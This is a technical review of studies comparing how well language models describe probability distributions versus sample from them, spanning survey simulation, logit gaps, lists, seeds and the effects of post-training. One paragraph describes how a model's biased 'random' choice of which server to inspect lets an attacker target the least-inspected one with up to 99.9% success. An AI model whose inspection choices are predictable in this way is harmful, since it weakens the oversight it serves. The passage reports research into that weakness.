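A model that describes a distribution correctly may just be copying the prompt. This objection applies strongly to the synthetic targets of Jang and colleagues, because writing the probabilities takes at most a conversion, such as turning "equal" into 0.2. Writing a list of 20 items takes easy arithmetic, such as working out that 70% of 20 is 14.

Jang and colleagues accept that describing a distribution is easier than sampling from it, but they reply that this difference matters because applications such as simulated surveys depend on sampling. This is a good answer for someone deciding how to use a model, but it is less convincing as evidence of what a model knows.

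Even if GPT-4o describes the distribution by copying it from the prompt, the sampling failure remains, because the total variation (TV) distance compares the draws with the target and doesn't use the model's description. But the possibility of copying does weaken the claim that GPT-4o *knows* a distribution that it cannot sample. On these targets, we can safely say only that it reads the probabilities correctly. The swap test shows slightly more, since the model must compare the two numbers to answer with the likelier option.

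The objection applies only partly to the naming test that Arabi and colleagues gave to the 1.5B model, because the model had to recognise every family except the coin on its own. It did well at naming five of the six families, but the median excess TV of its draws from those five ranged from 0.37 to 0.82.

The sampling prompts already named the distribution, so knowing the name could not have fixed those draws. For some distribution families, the prompts also gave the formula for the probabilities. The model still had to turn the name or formula into the right probabilities for its own answers.

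Copying explains much less in a recognition test by Xiao and colleagues. They used Python to generate 100 zeros and ones at each of 11 probabilities, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They then showed Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct one dataset and one candidate probability, and asked whether the data came from that probability. They didn't tell the model which probability they had used, so it had to compare the outcomes with the candidate.

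Llama judged all 121 pairings of dataset and candidate, and Xiao and colleagues repeated this five times. The model was good at rejecting wrong candidates and made only minor errors on the right ones. Its accuracy on the right ones is important because 110 of the 121 pairings are mismatches, so a model that always answered "no" would be correct 91% of the time. Some errors on the right candidates are understandable because a fair coin can easily give 45 ones in 100 flips.

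Xiao and colleagues then had Llama draw the 100 values itself at each probability and judge those datasets in the same way. Its accuracy on the right candidates dropped sharply, except at probabilities of 0 and 1, where a constant answer is correct. Llama also tended to accept candidates above the requested probability, which suggests that its draws contained too many ones. Direct counts of the ones, which don't depend on Llama's judgement, also showed that its draws were biased.

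Llama could therefore use information about a coin's bias that it had not copied from the prompt, yet it still failed to reproduce a bias that the prompt stated. This is better evidence of a gap than GPT-4o's written probabilities, but it comes from one model and from distributions with only two outcomes. Accepting or rejecting a proposed bias is also easier than estimating the bias unaided.

The gap nearly disappeared when the 1.5B model had the harder task of writing out probabilities that the prompt did not list. On the 100 targets from other families, its readable lists had a median TV of 0.71 from the target, compared with a median excess TV of 0.59 for its draws. Arabi and colleagues also had a program draw from such lists, a method called *verbalized sampling*.

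The most favourable version pooled ten lists for each target and gave the model the possible outcomes. It lowered the excess TV of the draws to 0.52, a modest improvement over asking for a draw directly.

GPT-4o never faced that harder task in Jang and colleagues' synthetic tests. The prompts already contained the target probabilities, so the tests can't show whether GPT-4o's descriptions would have remained accurate if the prompts had required a real calculation, or become as unreliable as the small model's.

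## Does describing still beat sampling when the model must supply the distribution itself?

With an opinion survey, the model mostly can't copy the distribution from the prompt. The prompt contains a question, the answer options and perhaps the name of a group, but not how many people chose each option. The target distribution comes from real respondents' answers.

One question from the Pew Research Center, for example, asks Americans how important it is to believe in God to be good and moral. Of those who replied, 54.8% chose "important" and 45.2% chose "not important". A model that answers "important" on every call has a total variation distance (TV) of 0.45 from the survey responses.

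Describing still beats sampling in nearly all the survey tests, but by less than on the synthetic targets. GPT-4o's mean total variation distance (TV) on the synthetic targets was 0.03 when it wrote out the probabilities and 0.52 when it drew answers. On 100 real survey questions, Jang and colleagues measured 0.22 for its descriptions and 0.46 for its pooled answers, a gap about half as large. The targets differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that GPT-4o's near-perfect descriptions of the synthetic targets depended heavily on having the numbers in the prompt.

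### Percentages, lists and token probabilities

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared three ways of getting a survey distribution out of the same model. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, and Anthropic's Haiku and Opus on three sets of questions:

- **OpinionQA** comes from Pew surveys of Americans. The researchers drew 100 questions from a set on which groups often disagree, and used the answers of Democrats, Republicans, men, women, Black people and white people as targets.
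- **GlobalOpinionQA** comes from two international surveys. They kept the 100 questions with the largest differences between countries. On drinking alcohol, for example, 95% of respondents in Pakistan chose "morally unacceptable", against 6% in Japan.
- **NYT Book Opinions** was new. The researchers asked 346 people how likely they were to read various books, based on a summary, with four possible answers. The set covers 235 books and the targets are the ratings of Democrats, Republicans, men and women.

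The book ratings are useful because the researchers collected them for their own study, so a model can't have seen them in training. Pew publishes its survey results, so a model may have seen some of those.

The researchers introduced the group in the prompt in one of two ways. With *persona steering*, they asked the model to simulate an answer from a group such as Democrats. With *few-shot steering*, they added five similar questions and the group's real answer percentages. This could have brought back the copying problem, so they started from the ten most similar questions and kept the five whose answer distributions differed most.

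They then measured the model's distribution from percentages it wrote, a list of 30 simulated answers in one response, or the token probabilities of the answer letters. Only the token probabilities give a sampled distribution, since the answers in a list aren't separate draws.

These are the mean TVs over the three datasets and both kinds of steering. Anthropic did not make token probabilities available.

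| Model | Stated percentages | List of 30 answers | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

Meister and colleagues define the *knowledge-to-simulation gap* as the extra error in the list, relative to the error in the stated percentages. For GPT-4 it is

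0.278 / 0.229 − 1 ≈ 21%

The gap ranges from 9% for GPT-3.5 to 44% for Opus, even though Opus had the most accurate stated percentages.

Some of this gap may be chance. Thirty random draws from the true human distribution would miss it by 0.115 on average, and the formula doesn't correct for that. If GPT-4 drew 30 answers faithfully from its own stated percentages, and this sampling error were independent of the 0.229 error in those percentages, the combined error would be roughly √(0.229² + 0.115²), or 0.26. The increase from 0.229 to 0.26 would account for about half of GPT-4's gap. The same rough calculation accounts for most of GPT-3.5's gap but only about a quarter of Opus's. A model can also reduce this chance error by counting out the right proportions as it writes the list.

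The difference between stated percentages and token probabilities is much larger, and noise from taking only 30 draws can't explain it because neither measure uses draws. GPT-4's error is more than twice as large with token probabilities as with stated percentages. All three models whose token probabilities were available did worse on average than assigning every option the same probability, which scores 0.363. Their token probabilities were concentrated on one or two answers.

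Meister and colleagues conclude that earlier research on whose opinions models reflect underestimated how well models can represent a group, because it mostly relied on token probabilities. That's right if the aim is to learn what a model can report about Democrats or Republicans. But someone who simulates a survey by asking for one letter per call will get answers that follow the token probabilities, so GPT-4's 0.550 is the relevant error for that use.

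The researchers also tried to correct the token probabilities by finding, for each dataset and type of steering, the temperature that brought them closest to the human answers. This cut GPT-4's error from 0.550 to 0.273, and GPT-3.5's from 0.455 to 0.296, which is close to the error of GPT-3.5's stated percentages. Much of the error in these two models therefore came from probabilities that were too sharp. Because the correction relies on the human answers, it can't be used for a new survey whose results aren't yet known.

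Llama-3-70B's error fell only from 0.495 to 0.469. A high enough temperature makes all the options about equally likely, which should have brought the error down to about 0.363. The temperature search may have stopped too early, or some options may have had a recorded probability of zero, which no temperature can raise. Either way, the result doesn't show that Llama's probabilities couldn't be corrected.

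Meister and colleagues also asked people to estimate the same percentages for OpinionQA and the book ratings. The human estimates had a mean TV of 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4's stated percentages and 0.259 for GPT-3.5's. People were not significantly better at judging their own group than another one. The researchers are not much reassured when a model matches human accuracy, because nobody would base a social survey on participants' guesses about what other people think.

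### One description against a hundred personas

Researchers who simulate surveys commonly use *persona prompting*. They ask a model to answer as a described person, repeat this for many people, and pool the answers. Jang and colleagues tested this method with GPT-4o on 100 OpinionQA questions with five-point answer scales. They took 100 personas from a Pew survey and described each by race, sex, age, education, income and party.

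With one call per persona, the pooled answers had a mean total variation distance (TV) of 0.46 from the real results. A single call that left out the personas and asked for the population's percentages gave a TV of 0.22. The prompt from verbalized sampling gave almost the same result, 0.23.

One test measured how much each persona's answers varied. GPT-4o answered 20 of the questions 50 times each as each of five personas. In 57 of the 100 question-persona pairs, it gave the same answer every time. In 80, one answer made up more than 90% of the responses.

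Six attributes describe a type of person, and people of the same type disagree. A persona's answers should therefore vary across samples, even though a real person who hears the same question twice will usually answer it the same way. Suppose a population is half Democrats, 70% of whom favour a policy, and half Republicans, 60% of whom favour it. Overall support is 65%. If every persona gives its party's most common answer, simulated support is 100%, a total variation distance of 0.35 from the true distribution.

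Now suppose the Republicans oppose the policy by 60 to 40. Real support is 55% overall, and the personas produce 50%. The pooled TV is only 0.05, even though the simulation has every Democrat in favour and every Republican against. A good pooled result can therefore hide a collapse within each group, depending on how the groups' most common answers differ.

Comparing the groups directly avoids this problem. Jang and colleagues did so for 25 questions with enough Democrats and Republicans in both the real and the simulated survey. The personas got the direction of the party difference right on 16, which is not much better than guessing.

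They also checked two other explanations for the poor pooled results. The first is that the personas didn't resemble the people who had answered each question, since the same 100 personas served for every question. The researchers therefore drew a new set for each question from its respondents, using the survey's own weights. The TV was 0.484, slightly worse than the original 0.459, though the difference could be chance. Better matching on the six attributes that describe each persona evidently doesn't help. Longer descriptions might, but this check didn't test them.

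The other explanation is that describing beats sampling only where the model happens to know the public's views, so sampling might be safer on unfamiliar questions. GPT-4o's errors in describing and in sampling had almost no correlation across questions (0.008). If it drew its answers from the distribution it states, it should sample badly on the same questions it describes badly. The low correlation fits Liu, Kaneko and Chu's finding that a model's most likely answer often differs from the one it states as most likely.

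Even on the 25 questions that GPT-4o described worst, its descriptions had a lower mean TV than the pooled personas (0.339 vs. 0.494). Choosing questions for their large describing errors makes this a hard test for describing.

The comparison still has a weakness, because it changes two things at once. In the describing call, the model is asked for percentages across the whole population, while in each persona call it is asked for an answer for one type of person. Asking for percentages for each persona and averaging them would separate the effects of the two changes. Meister and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same group and the same steering for every method, and stated percentages still did better.

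Jang and colleagues repeated their comparison on three small open models. They used the same 100 questions and a further 24 Pew questions with two, three or four options. Here are the mean TVs:

| Model | Personas, 100 questions | Described, 100 questions | Personas, 24 questions | Described, 24 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.436 | 0.293 | 0.254 | 0.184 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.525 | 0.241 | 0.299 | 0.199 |
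| Qwen3-8B | 0.465 | 0.240 | 0.362 | 0.202 |

Describing was better than sampling for every model and every number of options. With two options the advantage was sometimes small. For example, Qwen3-8B's error on eight questions was 0.198 when sampling and 0.182 when describing.

The even smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct had hardly any gap when it had to work out distributions such as those of dice rolls. Model size and the task may each explain part of the difference. A model can pick up a rough idea of public opinion from its training text, but it has to calculate the distribution of the highest of several dice.

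### Too little spread in newer models

The models in these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including two newer models from July 2026, Claude Opus 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol, on data from economic games and a personality questionnaire. One of its scores is the ratio of the standard deviation of a model's predictions to that of the human answers. A ratio of 1 means the predictions are as spread out as the answers.

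The ratio was between 0.53 and 0.70 for the six leading general-purpose models. Claude Opus 5 came closest to the human average but had the narrowest spread, at 0.53. Centaur-70B, a version of Llama fine-tuned on psychology experiments, had a ratio of 0.93.

Much of this could be good prediction, though it looks like the collapse that Jang and colleagues found. In most of these tasks, the model predicts a person's answer from some information about them, and best guesses should vary less than people's answers do. If the information accounts for 36% of the variance in people's answers, perfect best guesses have only 60% of the human standard deviation, because √0.36 = 0.6. Best guesses and faithful draws conflict here as they did in the trivia example. Centaur-70B ranked second of the 20 models at matching distributions and 18th at predicting individuals.

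One task comes closer to a pure sampling test. The model sees only the rules of a game and chooses a first move, and Huang and colleagues measure how far the resulting moves are from those of real players, using the Wasserstein distance. A fresh sample of human players would score about 2.0. Claude Opus 5 scored 26.7 and GPT 5.6 Sol 24.9, no better than the older Llama-3.3-70B at 24.2. Centaur-70B and the general-purpose DeepSeek V3.2 both scored 16.9. On this task at least, newer general-purpose models didn't behave more like a varied group of people.

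The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.3-70B on about 650,000 examples, mostly records of human behaviour. The match with human distributions improved by 46% to 63%, while individual predictions improved by 4% to 12%. So the narrow spread is not inevitable, and a model trained this way may gain less from describing a distribution instead of sampling from it.

### Right effects, wrong distributions

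A simulation can reproduce the main finding of an experiment and still get the spread of answers wrong. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) gave 11 models the tasks from nine published experiments on operations management, the study of how firms handle stock, forecasts, auctions and queues. Qwen2.5-72B reproduced the original findings of seven experiments, under a stricter significance test than the human replication used. But the models' answers were often distributed differently from people's, and a mismatch in spread was an important reason.

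In one experiment, participants forecast demand from past sales. The researchers measure how strongly each forecast responds to the previous error, where 0 means no response. The ideal response is 0 in a stable market and 0.94 in an unstable one. People overreact in the stable market (0.59) and underreact slightly in the unstable one (0.89). GPT-4 erred in the same directions (0.164 and 0.331), so the result counts as a successful replication, but its response in the unstable market was little more than a third of people's.

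Collapsed answers can also get the direction of an effect right. If a treatment raises the share of people who buy a product from 40% to 60%, a model that always gives the most common answer goes from 0% to 100%, which is the right direction but five times the right size. If the treatment raises the share from 60% to 80%, the same model answers "buy" every time in both conditions and shows no effect.

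Some results from the queueing experiment look like the first case. Customers in the experiment see the wait for a product and decide whether to buy it. A short wait can be a bad sign if other customers know how good the product is. At the shortest wait, GPT-4 bought 100% of the time when no other customers knew the quality, and 11.7% of the time when some might know. People also buy less when others might know, so GPT-4 got the direction of the effect right.

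This study is weaker evidence about sampling than the surveys, because the prompts told the models to maximise profit and didn't ask for the choice of a randomly selected participant. Zhang and colleagues worded the prompts this way to avoid steering the models towards known human biases. But a model that tries to find the best decision has reason to give the same answer repeatedly, so some of the missing spread may come from the instructions.

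### Where describing loses its advantage

The survey comparisons together cover nine models, and the results depend on what the model has to describe. When Meister and colleagues' prompts named a group, stated percentages beat the list of 30 answers in 29 of 30 combinations of model, dataset and steering. The exception was GPT-3.5 on the book ratings with persona steering, where the list had a TV of 0.226 and the percentages had a TV of 0.239.

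When the prompts named no group, stated percentages lost their advantage over lists. On OpinionQA and the book ratings, each did better in five of the ten comparisons. Token probabilities were still worse than stated percentages in every case, with or without a group, so the advantage over separate draws is robust in these data.

A description can also be inaccurate even when it beats a poor sampler. With persona steering, which gives the model only the group's name, GPT-4's stated percentages on OpinionQA had a TV of 0.181, less than half the 0.381 for equal probabilities. On the book ratings, the one dataset the models can't have seen in training, equal probabilities had a TV of 0.223, and none of the five models' stated percentages did better with the same steering. The best was GPT-3.5's 0.239, and GPT-4 had 0.248.

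Adding five examples of the group's real survey ratings of other books to the prompt helped a little, with Opus, GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B all reaching about 0.21. They may not have had much room to improve, because only about 18 people from each group rated each book. By a rough calculation, with so few raters even a perfect description of the whole group's views would differ from the recorded ratings by about 0.15.

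But under persona steering, the models also overestimated how keen Democrats are to read. On average, they estimated that 25% of Democrats would be "very likely" to read a given book and 13% "very unlikely", while the real figures were 12% and 33%. The examples reduced this error considerably. People who estimated the same percentages made a similar but smaller mistake.

Weaker models may not produce a usable description. Meister and colleagues left out several models for this reason. Llama-3-8B followed the instructions for stating percentages only 40% of the time, and a 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek programming model never did. In Jang and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct returned a readable distribution for 82 of the 100 questions.

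A better sampling method can also close the gap. When Jang and colleagues varied the wording and the order of the options between personas, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's pooled answers had a TV of 0.276, slightly better than the 0.293 for its descriptions.

Some simulations need an answer from each simulated person, for example because that person's later decisions depend on it. A single set of population percentages doesn't provide these individual answers. Meister and colleagues suggest asking the model for percentages and then using separate software to draw answers from them. This restores the spread of answers but keeps any error in the percentages. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can't check the size of that error in advance for a group that nobody has surveyed.

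## Why can a model describe what it cannot sample?

Describing a distribution and sampling from it require different token probabilities. When GPT-4o writes "A: 0.70, B: 0.30", roughly one token is correct at each step, so it should give that token nearly all the probability. When it samples from this distribution, A and B are both correct, and it should give them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. A model that gives nearly all the probability to its most likely token will therefore describe the distribution well but sample from it poorly.

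Suppose a description takes ten tokens, and at each step the model gives the right token a probability of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1. At temperature 1, the whole description is correct on only 35% of calls (0.9¹⁰). Now raise every token probability to the fifth power and rescale, which is what a temperature of 0.2 does. The description is then correct on 99.98% of calls. But the same sharpening turns a faithful 70/30 draw into 98.6/1.4:

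0.7⁵ / (0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵) ≈ 0.986

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about prompts in general. It argues that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to whatever the prompt requests. When asked for one US state, the model names a popular one, and direct prompting kept returning California and Texas. When the prompt asks for states with probabilities, the most typical response is a distribution. Averaged over ten trials, Claude 4 Sonnet's stated probabilities were close to how often the states appear in RedPajama, a public collection of training text.

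### How wide the logit gap is

Jang and colleagues read GPT-4o's token probabilities for four of their targets. For the 70/30 choice, the logit gap was 14.75 nats, where the correct gap is 0.85. At temperature 1, B would come up about once in 2.5 million draws. The temperature that would restore 70/30 is the actual gap divided by the correct one:

T = 14.75 / ln(0.7/0.3) = 14.75 / 0.847 ≈ 17.4

At 2, the highest temperature that OpenAI's interface allows, B would still appear only about once in 1,600 draws.

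Stating the probabilities in the prompt widened the gap, which was 6.50 nats without them. On the target with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5%, the top two options should be 0.29 nats apart. They were tied when the prompt gave no distribution and more than 16 nats apart when it did. The percentages seem to act as evidence about which option is the right answer, though Jang and colleagues made this comparison on only these two targets.

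The narrowest logit gap between the top answer and a runner-up was 3.75 nats, on the 50/30/20 target. A gap of that size predicts a runner-up about 2% of the time, which matches how often GPT-4o gave one in the 200 calls.

A temperature of 17.4 would also make A and B very rare, because even a token 50 nats below A would have about 6% of A's probability, and the vocabulary has tens of thousands of such tokens. Software could forbid every token except the valid options, but the right temperature would still depend on the prompt. The 40/30/15/10/5 target needs a temperature of about 56 just to correct the ratio between its top two options.

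No finite temperature produces the even split between 1 and 5. Their log-probabilities differed by 9.21 nats, so the ratio of their probabilities at temperature T is e^(9.21/T), which is close to 1 only when T is very large. At T = 100 the split is about 52/48, but 2, 3 and 4, which should never appear, have also become likely.

Other decoding settings don't help much either. Gu and colleagues varied temperature, top-p and top-k (which keeps only the k most likely tokens) on models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, and every combination they tried failed their tests of fit. At temperatures from 2.5 to 10, the models often didn't answer in the requested format.

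A model's distribution can be wrong in ways other than being too sharp. For the coin with a 0.005 probability of heads, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct should have favoured tails by 5.3 nats, but it favoured heads by about 0.7. On the 100 targets from other families, Arabi and colleagues used the answer key to pick the best temperature for each target, which removed only 19% of that model's median error. Sharpening explains GPT-4o's collapse much better than this small model's errors.

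### Why lists work

A list has something close to one right token at each step too. After seven As and two Bs, the item that completes a 70/30 list of ten is B. Jang and colleagues varied the length of the list they requested from GPT-4o, with 40 lists per length. These are the TV values:

| Target | 1 item | 2 items | 5 items | 10 items | 20 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5, equal | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
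| Fair coin | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 70/30 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Skewed, five options | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Asking a model for a list of one item is equivalent to drawing a single sample, and it fails in the same way. Adding a second item to the list reduces the error by at least 40% on every target. The larger number of items can't explain this improvement, because more draws from a collapsed distribution would only repeat the same answer.

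When asked for a list of samples, GPT-4o constructs a sequence with the right proportions and writes nearly the same one on every call. Jang and colleagues collected ten lists of 20 items for each of five target distributions and compared the order of the items between lists. The rank correlation, which is 1 when the order is the same, was at least 0.96 on every target and 1.00 on three of them. Independent draws would have been in a different order each time. The coin lists tended to alternate between heads and tails, while the lists for the skewed target grouped repeated values together.

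This account fits short lists less well. If GPT-4o wrote the same list of two on every call for the 70/30 target, its TV would be 0.20 (for A, B) or 0.30 (for A, A). The measured value was 0.06, so the lists must have varied between calls. The check on order covered only lists of 20, and it's unclear why asking for two items produces some of the variety that is missing when asking for one.

Gu and colleagues also found good proportions but poor randomness in Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025. When they requested 1,024 digits at once, the digits sometimes appeared at about the right frequencies, but some lists repeated the same values every ten items. The first item, which has no earlier items to balance, did not follow the target distribution across repeated lists.

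When separate requests included all the earlier draws, the digits were fairly evenly spread, though each tended to be far from the one before. When the prompt contained only the latest draw, the answers became strongly biased and jumped between low digits (1 and 2) and 7. The model evidently needs to see all the earlier draws to keep the proportions right.

### Random numbers that the model writes itself

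One of Jang and colleagues' ten prompts gave GPT-4o a sampling algorithm that starts with choosing a random number. But choosing that number means sampling from a uniform distribution, so the algorithm requires the ability to sample that the model lacks.

A uniform random number between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of 0.29. For the 70/30 target, the numbers GPT-4o wrote had a standard deviation of only 0.06, too small for them to reach the range assigned to B. Jang and colleagues also asked GPT-4o for a random decimal with no other task, and all 200 answers fell between 0.27 and 0.76. On two of the five targets, GPT-4o's choice also often didn't follow from the number it had written.

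Models trained to reason at length have the same problem. Gu and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on uniform digits, uniform decimals and a bell curve. All four failed the tests of fit on all three distributions, although their reasoning usually described the distribution correctly. One summary of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning gives 7 as a hypothetical random number, then describes an internal generator producing 3, though the experiment included no generator. The final answer was 8.

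Qwen3-8B did worse with reasoning switched off, answering 42 every time it was asked for a number from 1 to 100. So reasoning adds some variety, but some answers still come up too often and others too rarely.

Some of the bias comes from the order of the options. Gu and colleagues asked a model to choose evenly among left, right, up, down and fire, and it favoured "up". When they listed the same words as up, down, left, right and fire, it favoured "left" and "right", a change that a preference for particular words can't explain.

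Their server example shows how such biases could help an attacker. They told three Gemini models to pick one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability, and made 1,024 calls to each model. An attacker who targets the least-inspected server would succeed 75% of the time if the choice were truly even. The success rate was 96.6% against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9% against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which each chose one of the servers on only about one call in a thousand.

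Models are also biased when they write longer "random" strings. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that these strings favour some characters over others, which skews any draw that depends on a single string.

### When the prompt supplies the random number

Gu and colleagues then put a genuine random number in the prompt. In one prompt, they gave the number 0.6394 and asked for a choice among red, green, blue, yellow, purple, pink and black, each with equal probability. Qwen3-32B divided the range from 0 to 1 into seven equal parts and found that 0.6394 falls in the fifth, which corresponds to purple. Across many such prompts, the answers followed the target distribution.

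Success depended on model size. In the Qwen3 family, the versions with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters failed the test of fit for digits, and every version from 4 billion up passed. Those four larger versions had the same test result to two decimals, as expected if they all converted the same supplied numbers correctly. Sampling from a bell curve requires harder arithmetic, and only versions with at least 8 billion parameters succeeded.

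The supplied number helps so much because it gives each prompt a single correct answer, which a sharply peaked model is good at producing. The variety in the answers comes from the different numbers in the prompts.

The models could even work through the code of a random number generator without being able to run it. Given the code and a starting value, called a *seed*, Qwen3-8B produced the correct digit 97.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 94.3%. When the models had to choose the seed themselves, they favoured certain seeds and the bias returned.

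Running code didn't fully solve the problem either. Gemini models wrote Python programs that called a random number function, but the software that ran the code appears to have started from the same seed each time, so the results repeated. The draws became reliable only when the prompt also told the model to set the seed, for example from the current time, and the model did so. Gemini 3 Pro set the seed consistently, but Gemini 2.5 did so less consistently.

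Gu and colleagues attribute the failure to *generating* random numbers, while Jang and colleagues attribute it to the probabilities that the network passes to the decoding software. Jang and colleagues describe the problem better when the answer is one token. A seed in the prompt works around the bad probabilities without correcting them, and the experiment doesn't explain how they became so sharp.

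### Before and after post-training

Post-training is the main suspect. Jang and colleagues compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions on the same five targets as the ten prompts, with 200 calls per target:

| Model | Base, mean TV | Tuned, mean TV | Targets with TV above 0.20, base | Same, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
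| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

A second run with a different random seed gave the same ordering in every family. But tuning helped Llama on the 70/30 choice, where its total variation distance (TV) fell from 0.15 to 0.02.

Meanwhile, Llama's descriptions improved slightly after tuning. When the prompt requested lists of 20, mean TV was 0.08 for the base version and 0.06 for the tuned version. Sharpening should have this effect, but the difference is small and comes from one model family.

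The base models are not good samplers either. On average, all three did slightly worse than the program that picks evenly among the options, which has a mean TV of 0.18. They came closer than the program to the 70/30 target, with TVs of 0.15, 0.03 and 0.08 against its 0.20, but did no better than it on the skewed five-option target. Some of their advantage over the tuned models may therefore come from spreading probability widely, which suits a fair coin or an even choice from 1 to 5.

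Gu and colleagues found a shift in the same direction when they measured token probabilities for a uniform choice of digit from 0 to 9, with reasoning switched off. The base version of Qwen3-8B gave each digit between 5% and 14%, but the post-trained version gave two digits a combined 97%. The TV distance from uniform rose from 0.12 to 0.77. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, it rose from 0.11 to 0.65.

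To see which part of post-training does the damage, Jang and colleagues turned to OLMo-2, an earlier model in the OLMo series, whose developers released a copy after every stage. The mean TV rose each time:

- 0.236 for the base model
- 0.321 after training on example answers
- 0.411 after preference training
- 0.442 after reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check, such as whether an answer to a mathematics problem is correct

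The first two stages of post-training added about the same amount, and the last added less. But each stage starts from the model produced by the previous one, so these numbers don't show what preference training or reinforcement learning would do if applied directly to a base model.

Further training does not always have this effect. Qwen2.5-Coder's developers continued training the Qwen2.5 base model on trillions of tokens, mostly code, without instructions. The resulting model had a mean TV of 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203, while the instruction-tuned version had 0.540.

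There is a confound in the comparison of base and tuned models. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so Jang and colleagues gave them three worked examples, while the tuned models received an ordinary chat prompt. They removed this difference in an experiment on the weights. They subtracted the base model's weights from the tuned model's, multiplied the result by a number s, and added it back to the base:

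weights = base + s × (tuned − base)

Setting s = 0 gives the base model, s = 1 gives the tuned model, and s = 1.25 takes the change from base to tuned further than the developers did in the released model. Every version received the same prompt with worked examples.

| s | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, base to example answers | 0.236 | 0.234 | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
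| Qwen2.5-7B, base to fully tuned | 0.198 | 0.248 | 0.291 | 0.379 | 0.459 | 0.519 |

With the prompt held constant, error still rises as more of the tuning update is applied. This is the strongest evidence that tuning itself increases the error in these two families. The result also suggests that the chat prompt caused part of Qwen's original result, because the tuned model's error was 0.459 here and 0.540 with the chat prompt.

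The average probability of the most likely answer also rose, from 0.59 at s = 0 to 0.95 at s = 1.25 for Qwen. A faithful sampler would average 0.46 on these targets, so Qwen became far too sharp. OLMo-2 reached only 0.48 at s = 1, close to the right value, yet its TV was 0.317. Much of OLMo-2's error must therefore come from favouring the wrong options, unless it was too sharp on some targets and too flat on others and these errors cancelled out in the average.

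### Rewards for single answers

There is a simple reason to expect reinforcement learning to cause collapse. As Arabi and colleagues point out, the usual rewards score one response at a time, while a distribution is a property of many. If the model gives answer x with probability π(x), and that answer earns a reward r(x), the average reward is

J = Σ π(x) r(x)

Expected reward is linear in the probabilities, so moving probability from a lower-scoring answer to a higher-scoring one always raises it. Suppose a scorer gives A, the likelier option in the 70/30 task, a reward of 0.7 and B a reward of 0.3. As in the trivia example, a faithful sampler then averages 0.58 and a model that always answers A averages 0.70, but here always answering A is wrong because the task asks for a 70/30 split.

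If the scorer instead treats A and B as equally good, every mixture of them gets the same reward, whether the model samples faithfully or collapses onto one answer. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves this for rewards that are 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. Any distribution over correct responses is then optimal, including one that puts all the probability on a single response. In that case the reward doesn't cause the collapse, but it doesn't prevent it either.

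*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests why training might make a model collapse onto a single response. A network can easily memorize one valid response, but it may be unable to represent the ideal distribution over all valid responses. The paper presents this as a qualitative prediction. This explanation is more persuasive for long responses than for a choice between A and B, where a network can represent any split.

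In practice, developers usually add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, often the model as it was before this stage. The penalty is a constant β times the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The best policy is then no longer a single answer. Its probabilities are proportional to the reference model's, multiplied by e^(r(x)/β), so for two options

new gap = old gap + (r(A) − r(B)) / β

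If the reference model has the correct gap of 0.85 nats, the rewards are 0.7 and 0.3, and β is 0.1, the new gap is 4.85 nats and B appears less than 1% of the time. With β at 1, the gap is only 1.25 nats and B appears 22% of the time. A strong penalty can therefore preserve much of the spread, but it also limits what the model learns from the reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the objective of maximising average reward creates the pressure to collapse, and that the penalty only opposes it.

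### Do people prefer typical answers?

Zhang and colleagues offer an explanation of what breaks the tie between equally good answers. People tend to like familiar, predictable text, so the ratings used in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, favour typical responses. They call this *typicality bias* and write the reward, apart from a noise term, as

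r(x) = true quality of x + α log π_ref(x)

where π_ref(x) is the base model's probability for the response and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula with the KL penalty gives, for equally good answers,

new gap = (1 + α/β) × old gap

So the bias acts like a lower temperature, and it amplifies whatever preference the base model already had.

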